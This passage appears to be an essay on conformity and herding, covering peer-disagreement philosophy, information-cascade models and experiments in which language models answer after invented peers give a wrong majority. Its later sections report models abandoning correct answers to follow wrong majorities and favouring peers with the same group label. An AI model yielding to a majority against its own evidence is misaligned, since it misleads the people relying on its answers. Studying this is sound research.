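Philosophers have argued about a more ordinary case, in which two people have the same evidence, are equally good at assessing it, and reach different conclusions. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argued in 2007 that each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own.

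Adam Elga defended a similar position, known as the equal weight view, in the same year. On this view, a person who disagrees with an equal should judge how likely each of them was to be right in such a dispute without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise, Elga argued, people could decide after every disagreement that they had been right, and eventually conclude that they were the better judge without checking any answers.

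Thomas Kelly disagreed. In his view, what someone should believe also depends on what the original evidence supports. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other didn't, their answers aren't equally justified, even if they feel equally confident. He also pointed out that splitting the difference can make two bad judgements look reasonable. Suppose two reviewers both misread clear evidence of a fault, and one gives the bridge a 70% chance of being safe and the other 90%. Settling on 80% gives their views equal weight, but the estimate is still far too high.

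The main question is whether someone can give their own opinion more weight because they reasoned well, even if they can't tell from the inside that they did. Elga and Christensen seem right that feeling sure is not enough. In the bridge example, the agent's odds of 19 to 1 are justified only if it is right about 95% of the time when it feels that sure. If it is right only 80% of the time, its check justifies odds of 4 to 1, and one equally reliable colleague who disagrees cancels it out. But Kelly is right that averaging opinions can't correct an error that everyone shares. An agent that can recheck the evidence by a different method should do so before deciding how much to defer.

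Christensen made an exception for extreme cases. If the friend announced that each person's share was $450, more than the whole bill, the other diner wouldn't have to treat the two answers as equally likely, because people usually have more reason to rule out a joke or a sudden lapse in themselves than in others. Asch's subjects arguably faced such a case, because the correct line was obvious.

### Whether Asch's subjects were rational to yield

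Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, argues in his 2007 essay *Asch's Conformity Experiment* (on Read the Sequences) that conforming in Asch's experiment wasn't automatically irrational. If three other people disagreed with him, and he knew they were honest and looking at the same lines, he would hope to notice his confusion and give their answer a better than even chance of being right, since he has no reason to think his eyesight is better than theirs.

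He then points to results suggesting that the subjects were not simply reasoning this way. Conformity levelled off at about three opponents, although larger majorities should have been more persuasive. It also fell when one other person dissented, even with a wrong answer, or when subjects could answer privately.

The plateau in conformity is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky attributes it to Bond and Smith's meta-analysis, but unlike Asch's experiments, that analysis found more conformity with larger majorities. A plateau could also be rational. If a subject thought the others' errors were correlated at 0.5, three opponents would be worth 1.5 independent ones, and fifteen would be worth only 1.9. Several of Asch's subjects did suspect that the others were following the first speaker.

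The effect of a dissenter who gave the correct answer has a similar explanation, because one independent ally can offset much of a majority worth fewer than two votes. It is harder to explain why a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer helped, though this may have made the group look less reliable. The effect of privacy is the clearest evidence of normative influence, since hiding the subject's answer doesn't change the evidence that the others' answers provide about the lines.

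Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he was too willing to defer, and argued that a rational subject should suspect that something odd is going on. A rough calculation supports them. People judging alone got 0.7% of the lines wrong, so a subject who thought there was even a 1% chance of a trick should have found a trick slightly more likely than his own mistake the first time everyone contradicted him. But another contributor to the blog where the essay appeared argued that subjects should conform when eight people contradict them, because people tend to overrate their own judgement.

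This dispute partly conflates what a subject should believe with what he should say. Yudkowsky suggests that an honest subject could say that line B looks right to him, but he has no reason to trust his own assessment over everyone else's. A bridge reviewer could likewise report that its check found a fault and add that its colleagues are probably right. It would then defer to the majority without hiding its evidence from whoever reports next.

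## How rational agents can herd into error

In the copying version of the bridge review, the group went wrong although every member reasoned sensibly. Two models from the early 1990s explain how this happens and how likely it is. Abhijit Banerjee published one. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the other, which is easier to follow. The agents in both models don't need acceptance and never miscalculate, so they are close to what people imagine when they expect capable AI agents to resist the crowd.

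### One reviewer after another

In the simpler model, the bridge is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Reviewers report one at a time, and each makes a private check that gives the right result with probability p, greater than one half. Their errors are independent. Each reviewer sees the earlier verdicts but not the earlier checks, and gives whichever verdict is more likely to be right. If the evidence is exactly balanced, the reviewer tosses a coin.

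Suppose p is 0.7 and the bridge is faulty. The first reviewer has only its own check to go on and reports what it found, so every later reviewer knows the result of that check.

The second reviewer knows the results of two checks. If the results agree, it gives the same verdict as the first reviewer. If they conflict, they cancel out, and it tosses the coin.

If the first two verdicts differ, the two checks must have differed too, so they cancel out and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. If both reviewers approved, the first approval gives odds of 7 to 3 that the bridge is sound. The second approval is weaker evidence because the second reviewer may have tossed the coin. After a first approval, the second reviewer approves 85% of the time if the bridge is sound and 65% of the time if it is faulty, so its approval gives odds of only 17 to 13. Together the two approvals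 favour a sound bridge by about 3 to 1. If the third reviewer's own check finds a fault, that gives odds of only 7 to 3 the other way, so the third reviewer approves whatever its check shows.

As in the earlier example, the third approval gives later reviewers no new information, so they all approve too. The hundredth reviewer sees 99 approvals but is no better informed than the third. If it finds the fault in its own check, it should still believe the bridge is sound, but with only 57% confidence.

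The chance of ending up in a wrong cascade follows from the first two verdicts. Both reviewers approve the faulty bridge if both checks miss the fault, which has probability (1 − p)², or if the first check misses it, the second finds it and the coin lands on approval, which has probability p(1 − p)/2. These add up to (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 19.5% when p is 0.7. The verdicts differ with probability p(1 − p), or 21%, and the process then starts again with the next two reviewers. Dividing the chance of a wrong start by the chance that a cascade starts at all gives the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong verdict:

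(2 − p)(1 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When each reviewer's private check has a 0.7 probability of being correct, theचance of a wrong cascade is 24.7%. On average, only about 2.5 reviewers report before a cascade begins, so in a group of a hundred, more than 97 checks have no effect.

### How much better checks help

The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict at different levels of accuracy. The last column is for a group that pools 21 checks and goes with the majority.

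| Accuracy of each check | One reviewer alone | Cascade, ties broken by coin | Cascade, ties broken by own check | 21 pooled checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 30.8% | 17.4% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 1.2% | under 0.001% |

Reviewers who copy still do better than reviewers who work alone, and more accurate checks make a wrong cascade less likely. But if reviewers break ties with a coin flip, copying never cuts the error rate by more than half, however accurate the checks are. With 99% accuracy, a reviewer working alone would be wrong 1% of the time, and a group that copies would be wrong about 0.5% of the time. Pooling the checks reduces errors far more. At 70% accuracy, the majority of 101 checks would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

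The coin toss strongly affects these figures. If a reviewer whose evidence is balanced reports its own check instead of tossing a coin, later reviewers can always tell from its verdict what the check showed, and at 90% accuracy the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 6.0% to 1.2%. The reviewer loses no accuracy, since both verdicts are equally likely to be right. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar effect of overconfidence. An agent that slightly overrates its own evidence will follow it where a perfectly calibrated agent would toss a coin, which benefits everyone later in the line.

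In this model, greater capability would therefore help AI agents by making the checks more accurate. But it might also remove the mild overconfidence that keeps private evidence reaching the group.

### Who reports first

A few early verdicts decide everything, so the same checks in a different order can lead the group to the opposite verdict.

Letting the best reviewer go first can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first reviewer's checks are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Every later reviewer then defers to the first, even when their own check conflicts. Because the group relies on a single check, it is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 24.7% when all the reviewers are equally accurate at 70%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such an agent a fashion leader, and mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority,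 as judges in some courts still do. A committee of AI agents that let its strongest model speak first would give up this protection.

But cascades break easily. Everyone in a cascade knows it rests on very little evidence, so a single new public finding can lead the next reviewer to give weight to its own check again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that among 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time if there is no public information. This rises to 86% if an average of one further signal becomes public during the sequence, and to 98% with an average of ten.

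When people fear punishment for dissent, each new supporter makes the majority harder to resist, but once a cascade has begun, further supporters don't strengthen it. One way to tell which is keeping a committee in agreement is to publish another independent test and see whether anyone changes their mind.

### Evidence strong enough to break a run

In the bridge example, no single check can give odds of more than 7 to 3. Economists call signals bounded if they have a limit like this. Once the crowd's odds pass the limit, no agent's private evidence can outweigh them. Signals are unbounded if the next agent always has some chance of receiving evidence strong enough to overrule the crowd, however confident the crowd is.

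*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) showed that agents can herd permanently on the wrong choice only if their signals are bounded. With unbounded signals, some agents would keep dissenting from a wrong consensus, and more of them than would dissent from a right one. Later agents would notice the extra dissent, and the wrong consensus would eventually collapse.

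A correct herd can take a long time to form, though. Smith and Sørensen say in their abstract that the average wait is infinite unless some signals reveal the truth with certainty. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz later found that the average can be finite or infinite, depending on how often very strong signals occur.

The result is also more complicated outside the simplest case. In the published version, Smith and Sørensen (2000) allowed agents to have different preferences, and found that beliefs can settle at a point where each type of agent keeps splitting between two actions and nobody can learn any more from the record. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) considers questions with more than two possible answers. Unbounded signals still lead the group to the truth, but they aren't necessary. Without them, whether the group learns can depend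 on what its members initially thought likely.

Running a program gives strong evidence of whether it works. This supports the weaker claim, discussed earlier, that capable agents would resist conforming on questions they can verify, as long as they check.

Even a tiny cost can stop reviewers from checking for themselves. Suppose each check costs a cent. The second reviewer knows what the first one found, and its own check could at most produce a tie, which wouldn't improve its chance of being right. It therefore saves the cent and copies the first. Everyone after it does the same, so the group is wrong 30% of the time, as often as a lone reviewer. Bikhchandani and colleagues report the same pattern in more general models, including ones with unbounded signals. As the crowd becomes more reliable, another check becomes less valuable, until it is no longer worth the cost. Computing time costs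 money, so agents that economise on it sensibly would have the same reason to stop checking.

### Saying more than yes or no

Cascades depend on verdicts that are too coarse to reveal the evidence behind them. If reviewers could report any probability from 0 to 100%, each report would reflect the reviewer's own check, and the next reviewer could work out what that check had shown.

However, slightly richer reports are not always better. Suppose that reviewers can also answer "unsure", which counts as 50%, and that the penalty for an answer is the square of its distance from the truth. A first reviewer whose check is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.3 if it reports what the check showed, and 0.25 if it says "unsure". It therefore always says "unsure", so the second reviewer learns nothing from it, and everyone ends up saying "unsure" too. With five possible answers instead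 of three, the group does much better. But when the checks are right only 51% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that 49 possible answers are no better than three.

Banerjee's model shows that even an unlimited choice of answers may not prevent herding. His agents look for one point on a line and gain only if they choose it exactly. Some have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless. A point that someone else has already chosen might be right, while a point just beside it almost certainly isn't. So agents copy earlier choices exactly, and they can all end up at the wrong point.

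Precise reports also mislead readers who misunderstand them. Eyster and Rabin studied agents who assume that everyone before them relied only on private evidence. The second agent's report already includes the first agent's evidence, so the third agent, who reads both reports, counts that evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. Such agents can become almost certain of something false. The error comes from their reasoning rather than from how the reports are shared, so a more capable agent should be better at avoiding it, provided it knows which reports each earlier agent had read.

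The most reliable remedy is to publish the evidence itself. If every reviewer can read every earlier check, evidence keeps accumulating and the group almost surely ends up right. If each reviewer sees only the previous reviewer's check, however, wrong cascades can still last forever. Seeing how earlier decisions turned out is not always enough either, because a committee can learn from the failure of a bridge it wrongly approved but not from a good design it rejected, which is never built.

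Another remedy is to keep the early reviewers apart. If the first 21 work alone and then reveal their verdicts together, anyone who follows their majority will be wrong 2.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% in the cascade. Working alone makes some of the early reviewers slightly less accurate, because they can't copy earlier verdicts. An agent that cares only about its own verdict has no reason to accept this, but one that cares about the group's accuracy does. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that altruistic agents could use their choices to pass on what they know. Copies of one AI model with a shared goal might do this readily, though because of that goal rather than because they reason better than selfish agents.

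### Agents who keep watching one another

Agents in a cascade decide only once, whereas members of a real committee can keep gathering evidence and reconsider. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) found that this reduces error much less than one would hope.

In their model, every agent receives a new private signal in each round, gives a verdict, and then sees everyone else's verdicts. The agents apply Bayes' rule correctly and gain nothing by agreeing with each other. Because evidence keeps arriving, they eventually learn the truth, but only slowly.

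Suppose most of the agents approve the bridge in the first round by chance. To dissent in the second round, an agent needs private evidence strong enough to outweigh that majority, and few will have it. When nobody dissents, everyone learns that nobody has very strong evidence against the bridge, which is a further small reason to approve. The amount of evidence an agent needs to dissent therefore keeps rising. Each agent's private evidence of the fault also grows from round to round, but it can take a long time to reach that amount.

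If the signals follow a normal distribution, a group of any size whose members see only each other's verdicts will in the long run make more mistakes than four agents who share their evidence. A thousand such agents would therefore use at most 0.4% of what they collectively know.

Harel and colleagues also proved that if a wrong consensus has lasted long enough, it is almost certain that every agent's own evidence, taken alone, points strongly to the right answer. This can't happen in an ordinary cascade. In the copying version of the bridge review, two of the eight checks missed the fault. Here all eight reviewers would have good evidence of the fault and still approve the bridge.

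This failure can also occur in early rounds. When a group grows but the total evidence per round stays fixed, each member knows less. For any given number of rounds, all members of a large enough group will almost certainly repeat the first round's majority verdict throughout. That verdict is right at most about 84% of the time, while agents who pooled their evidence would be right 97.7% of the time by the fourth round.

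A wrong consensus rarely forms, however, if each agent's signal stays equally informative as the group grows, because the first majority is then very likely to be right. In a related result by Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, cited in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016), agents each have one private signal and repeatedly observe one another's best guesses, and they learn the truth as their network grows. Harel and colleagues also assume that agents think only about the present round. An agent that looked further ahead might dissent to inform the others or to provoke a revealing response. Harel and colleagues conjecture that their results would still hold with such agents, but they haven't proved it.

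Despite the name, the agents in "rational groupthink" differ from the groups Janis described, which neglected to look for evidence and protected one another's self-esteem. These agents constantly gather evidence and have no self-esteem to protect. Seeing one another's evidence would free them from a wrong consensus, but better reasoning would not.

### Reputation and comfort

So far the agents have wanted nothing except to be right. Economists have also modelled rational agents with other motives.

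David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed in 1990 that managers imitate one another to protect their reputations. They assumed that able managers tend to agree because they all have some accurate information, while poor managers guess at random. A manager who contradicts a colleague therefore looks less able, regardless of whether the decision is sound. If both make the same choice and it fails, observers can blame bad luck. A manager can thus act rationally by following a colleague even when his own information favors a different choice.

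An AI agent has no career to worry about, but training could reward the same behaviour if developers judged agents partly by how often they agreed with other respected AI models. The motive for herding in this model is a concern with looking competent, which an agent could have without wanting to be liked.

In Roland Bénabou's 2013 model of groupthink, people in a shared project enjoy believing that it will succeed, so they are tempted to ignore bad news. If others ignore the news and continue with the project, they make the eventual losses worse for everyone. The truth is then more painful to face, which gives each person more reason to ignore it too. Denial therefore spreads when one person's denial harms the rest. When it benefits the rest, the truth is less painful for them and easier to accept.

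Intelligence would not protect the people in Bénabou's model from denial, because they are already intelligent and weigh its downsides. But an agent that took no comfort from hopeful beliefs would have no reason to join them in denial. Of the models in this section, his gives the most support to the idea that artificial agents would escape groupthink because they lack human feelings.

### What people do in cascade experiments

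Examples from ordinary life are suggestive but hard to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Laboratory experiments are easier to interpret because the experimenters know exactly what each person has seen.

Anderson and Holt reported the first laboratory cascades in 1997. Their subjects took turns guessing which of two urns was in use. Each saw a private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses, but didn't see the earlier draws. As the theory predicts, some went along with earlier guesses that contradicted their own draw. In an experiment with traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, some of the traders also followed others' wrong choices over their own signals.

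But people copy less than a rational agent would. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma et al., 2026) summarises a 2010 meta-analysis by Georg Weizsäcker, who found that subjects in such experiments followed their own signals more often than was good for them. A 2013 reanalysis with more data found a smaller bias in the same direction. This bias makes individuals somewhat less accurate, but it also means their choices reveal evidence that a more rational person's choices would not. A group of perfect reasoners might therefore be more prone to cascades than a group of people.

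People also make errors that hurt the group. In a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, four people moved in each round and could see what people in earlier rounds had done. If each person in the second round adds the first round's evidence to their own, someone in the third round who adds up the four second-round reports will count the first round's evidence four times. To correct for this, they should subtract it three times, which means partly moving away from the first round's answers. Subjects hardly ever did this, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

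Agranov and colleagues tested the repeated setting that Harel and colleagues had analysed. They had 606 subjects guess whether an urn contained mostly red or mostly green balls. Each game lasted twenty rounds, and in every round each subject saw a new draw that matched the urn's main colour 60% of the time. Subjects who also saw the others' guesses did significantly better than those who saw only their own draws. But when subjects could see only the others' guesses, groups of eight did no better than groups of four, which roughly matches the theory. Larger groups did better when subjects could also see the others' draws.

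Some groups of eight saw all the draws, and others also saw all the guesses. The guesses contained no extra information about the urn, yet people who could see them did better. They relied on the guesses mostly when the draws were nearly balanced and the count was hard to judge. Subjects who scored high on a short intelligence test used the guesses about as much as those who scored low, and both benefited. So imitation can also make up for people's mistakes in handling evidence, a benefit that an agent that never miscounted would not get.

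### Music Lab

Music Lab, the best-known large experiment on copying, involved a choice with no right answer. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who published it in 2006, let visitors to a website listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth they could not, so its downloads served as a measure of each song's appeal.

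*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of the experiment for AI agents, summarises the original results. In the worlds with visible download counts, success was more unequal and harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. When Hashemi and colleagues reanalysed the human data, the choices of the first 30 visitors predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did, but only in the worlds with the ranked list.

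That looks like a cascade, though the early leaders later lost some of their advantage. In 2022 Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the data by splitting each world's downloads into earlier and later halves and comparing each half with the ninth world. The later downloads matched the songs' appeal more closely than the earlier ones, so the worlds were slowly correcting themselves.

The theory offers a plausible explanation. A reviewer in a cascade ignores its own check, but visitors to Music Lab could listen to a song before downloading it, and a high download count didn't make a bad song sound better. The counts probably had much of their effect earlier, by influencing which songs people listened to. A good song that few people tried would have recovered slowly, and even more slowly if a ranked list put it at the bottom.

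## How AI models respond to a majority that is wrong

Asch used a room full of accomplices to test conformity in people. To test a language model, an experimenter can write answers such as "Participant 1: C" and "Participant 2: C" into the input, then ask for the model's own answer. Because the peers are invented, the experimenter can choose their number, answers and supposed identities. The model would also receive a real peer's answer as text, so it can't distinguish invented peers from real ones.

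### The first experiments

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used only factual questions that the model had answered correctly by itself. The model then answered last in a conversation where one to nine participants had all given the same wrong answer. All four models sometimes switched to that answer. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 hardly changed when the participants gave random wrong answers instead, so the participants' agreement had misled it, not the extra text.

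The models were less likely to give up answers they had been confident about. Across 57 academic subjects, Llama 3 conformed more where its accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.78. This is what one would expect if models treat their peers' answers as evidence. The effect of tone is harder to explain that way. Peers who sounded certain were more persuasive than neutral ones, but peers who sounded unsure were less persuasive than neutral ones for two models and more persuasive for the other two.

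Models trained to follow instructions conformed less than versions trained only to predict text. This is some evidence against the idea that training on human approval teaches models to conform, although instruction training usually combines several methods.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 difficult reasoning questions, and tested eleven models on it alongside six scripted peers. In the simplest test, the peers all gave a wrong answer. In a "trust" test, they answered several earlier questions correctly before getting the last one wrong. In a "doubt" test, they got the earlier questions wrong and the last one right.

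Weng and colleagues defined the conformity rate as the share of questions that a model got right alone and wrong after seeing its peers' answers. The rate averaged 23.5% in the simplest test, 31.3% in the trust test and 47.2% in the doubt test for the largest model in each of five series. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rates were 24.4%, 37.9% and 26.6%.

The 47.2% mostly reflects too much distrust of the group rather than conformity. The peers' final answer in the doubt test was correct, so a model that got the question wrong had rejected the majority's answer, which it would have given itself if asked alone. Some of the extra conformity in the trust test may be reasonable, because peers who have been right several times deserve more weight.

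### Misled or corrected

If better reasoning protects against the crowd, more capable models should lose fewer right answers to wrong majorities without becoming less willing to accept corrections. Weng and colleagues also ran a test in which all six peers were right, which makes it possible to compare the two:

| Model | Right answers lost when peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right |
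|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 10.0% | 29.0% |

The smallest Qwen2 model copied its peers almost regardless of what they said. In each series, the largest model lost far fewer right answers than the smallest, but it also accepted fewer corrections. The difference between the two columns roughly measures how well a model distinguishes good advice from bad. Between the smallest and largest models, it grew from 3 to 27 percentage points in Qwen2, from 10 to 21 in Llama 3, and from −3 to 19 in Llama 3.1.

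*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones after seeing the answers of six peers. Each model answered a question, saw the peers' answers and then answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six were wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 51.5% when all six were right. The paper concludes that wrong majorities do more harm than right ones do good, because the abandonment rate rose by 47 percentage points and the correction rate by only 19.

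Part of this asymmetry comes from the comparison Qu and colleagues chose. In their divided groups, three peers gave the right answer and three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. Making the group unanimously right added only three votes for that answer, whereas making it unanimously wrong removed all three and put six behind a single error. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together than the increases. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. One of the four models, Qwen2.5, followed wrong majorities slightly less often (95.5% of the time) than right ones (98.2%).

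When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models' mistakes also became more alike. A model that started with a wrong answer ended up with the peers' wrong answer 56.8% of the time, compared with about 20% when the peers were divided or right. If the same thing happened on a committee, members who had made unrelated mistakes could end up sharing one, and a vote would no longer cancel out their errors.

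Not every changed answer is due to the group, however. The models still changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure. Some models answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice.

### Size and lucky guesses

*LLMs Trust Their Own* used stricter conditions. It tested twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Seven peers all gave the same wrong letter without explanation. A question counted only if the model had answered it correctly in a separate session, and a model counted as conforming only if it switched to the peers' answer.

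The models conformed 13.3% of the time on average, well below the 32% in Asch's 1951 report. On eight of the tasks, the two smallest models averaged 27.8%, the six medium-sized ones 10.4%, and the four with at least 27 billion parameters 7.1%. Llama 3.2 3B accounts for much of this difference. It conformed 40.8% of the time across all nine tasks, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. The overall correlation between size and conformity was not statistically significant.

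Larger models answered many more questions correctly on their own, and the paper attributes the effect of size to this. Lucky guesses could explain part of the effect. Suppose a weak model knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60. It will guess right about 15 times, so it will get about 55 right. If it then keeps every answer it knows but follows the wrong majority wherever it guessed, it will drop 15 of those 55 correct answers, for a conformity rate of about 27%.

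A stronger model that knows 90 of the answers and treats its guesses the same way will have a conformity rate of 2.7%. It will look ten times more independent, even though both models follow the same sensible policy.

Real models don't always either know an answer or guess, but the results fit this explanation. The fourteen combinations of model and task in which conformity exceeded 32% had a median solo accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 69.0% for the rest. A committee of larger models would still lose fewer right answers, but their lower conformity rate doesn't show that they are less inclined to follow others when unsure.

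### Harder questions

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested models with pictures, which let them adjust the difficulty in small steps. In one task, a model had to say which of two colours matched a third. The more similar the two colours were, the more likely a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was to repeat its invented peers' wrong answer. The rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97.

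Bellina and colleagues measured conformity as the probability that a model answered wrongly with peers present, without subtracting the probability that it answered wrongly alone. Some of this correlation could therefore come from ordinary mistakes on hard pictures. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* found a similar pattern using only questions that the models had answered correctly alone. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models.

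Bellina and colleagues also found that once they took difficulty into account, a model's performance had no significant effect on conformity. They conclude that making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily make it less susceptible. Their analysis can't establish this, because "performance" meant how strongly a model favoured the right answer on a particular set of pictures. They also rescaled each model's results relative to its own lowest and highest values, which removes most of the difference between strong and weak models.

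In a direct comparison of models, larger models conformed less on simple tasks but were still vulnerable near the limits of their ability. Greater capability would raise those limits but not remove them. People also tend to give more capable agents harder problems, so these agents might work near their limits just as often as weaker agents do now.

### Frontier models and missing words

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of the newest models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

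The researchers wanted a task as natural for a language model as judging lines is for a person, so they asked the models to fill in missing words. In one of the ten sentences, an old bridge looked solid from a distance, but an inspection revealed that its supports were badly ______. Each model completed each sentence 100 times so that the researchers could see which words it favoured and how strongly. For example, a model might write "corroded" 70 times and "damaged" 30 times.

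Rajasekaran and Vasileiou then offered the model two words to choose between, along with two others that fitted poorly. The model answered 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked whichever of the first two it chose less often. They repeated this with one, two, five and ten other participants.

When the model already used both words, ten participants raised how often it chose the less favoured one by an average of 49 percentage points. Even a single participant raised it by 22 points. The increase was smaller for words the model had never written. It averaged 30 points if the word gave the sentence nearly the same meaning as the model's favourite, 24 if the meaning was partly similar, and zero if it was very different.

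All six models followed the group towards plausible words. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five participants to ten made little difference, and GPT-6 Sol followed ten slightly less than it followed five.

These models could be giving the group's opinion the same weight for plausible and implausible words, even though they seem to follow it only for plausible ones. Suppose the group's opinion always multiplies the odds of a word by ten. A model that would otherwise choose a word 30% of the time would then choose it 81% of the time. But the probability of a one-in-a-thousand word would rise only to about 1%, which 100 trials could easily miss. An agent that treated the group purely as evidence would behave the same way.

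Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare the shift towards words a model already used to informational influence, and the shift towards words it had never written to normative influence. They add that they are not claiming the models feel social pressure. Even as labels, these terms don't fit well, because a model that always writes "corroded" may still rate "rusted" as a good answer. Switching to "rusted" after others choose it needn't mean going against its own judgement.

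The experiment is also small, with only 36 pairs of words that a model already used, two of them from Gemini 4 Argon. But it shows that the newest models still follow a majority when they have little reason to prefer their own answer. Following the majority did no harm here, since either word would complete the sentence.

### What chain-of-thought reasoning changes

If models conform because they answer too hastily, letting them reason first should reduce conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering cut the average conformity rate from 13.3% to 6.7%. The rate fell from 7.1% to 2.6% for the four largest models and from 27.8% to 14.3% for the two smallest. Larger models now conformed significantly less than smaller ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between size and conformity.

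This is some of the best evidence for the argument from better reasoning. The most capable models benefited proportionally at least as much as the weakest, and working through a question seems to have given them grounds for keeping their own answer. But all the majorities were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether reasoning made the models better at telling right majorities from wrong ones or just less likely to change their answers.

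Qu and colleagues tested how step-by-step reasoning affects models' responses to both wrong and right majorities. With it, models abandoned 36.5% of their right answers when faced with a unanimous wrong majority, down from 63.9% without it. They were also less likely to accept a correction, even when all six peers were right. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model's first explanation stays in its input and influences its second answer. For example, a model that has written out a faulty argument for option B may continue to rely on it.

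That can't fully explain the effect of reasoning. The models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* couldn't see their earlier answers, yet reasoning still halved their conformity. Reasoning may help most before a model has committed to an answer, but neither experiment tested this directly.

These models also normally answer immediately and reason at length only when asked. Developers now train most leading models to reason at length, which might make them better at judging whether an objection is sound. That ability matters more than how often they change their minds.

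### Allies and group labels

Asch's subjects made about a quarter as many errors when one accomplice answered correctly as when all of them were wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found no significant effect from replacing one of seven wrong peers with a correct one, with average conformity going from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. The small and medium-sized models mostly stayed with the wrong answer until the correct peers nearly outnumbered the wrong ones.

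An agent that merely counted votes would also gain little from one correct peer, because six wrong peers would still outnumber it by five. The models' result may therefore not be the failure it appears to be when compared with people. Perhaps an ally helps people mainly by making it easier to disagree, which would matter less for a model that disagrees just as readily alone. The result may also depend on the task. With Bellina and colleagues' pictures, conformity fell markedly when only a fifth of the peers answered correctly.

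Group labels are harder to defend as evidence. The experimenters told each model that it was in Group Blue and labelled its peers Blue or Green. A peer's colour is no guide to its accuracy, but conformity still rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when the wrong majority was Blue, and fell to 4.2% when it was Green.

Other labels had similar effects. Models followed peers described as AI assistants 17.4% of the time and peers described as human 11.8% of the time, though the 11.8% rate did not differ significantly from the rate without labels. They followed a majority from their own model family 16.4% of the time and a majority of GPT models 6.9% of the time. Averaged over the three kinds of label, models followed their own group 16.7% of the time and the other group 7.6% of the time.

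If anything, a careful agent should do the opposite with model families, because models from the same family share more of their mistakes.

A correct peer from the other group could even increase conformity, which rose to 21.4% when the majority shared the model's label and the one correct peer didn't. Counting votes can't explain this, because a vote for the right answer made the wrong one more likely. In a company that uses agents from several developers, the agent that spots a mistake may well come from a different developer than the majority.

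Chain-of-thought reasoning removed most of these effects. The averages became 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other, neither significantly different from the 6.7% without labels. People show much stronger favouritism of this kind, as Abrams's psychology students did. The paper suggests that models learn from human writing to trust insiders, and that this habit is easier to override than an evolved motive.

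The results support the idea that a model can learn a human social habit without having the need that produced it in people. They don't fit well with a general wish to please, because a model that wanted approval would have no reason to agree with Group Green less than with unlabelled strangers.

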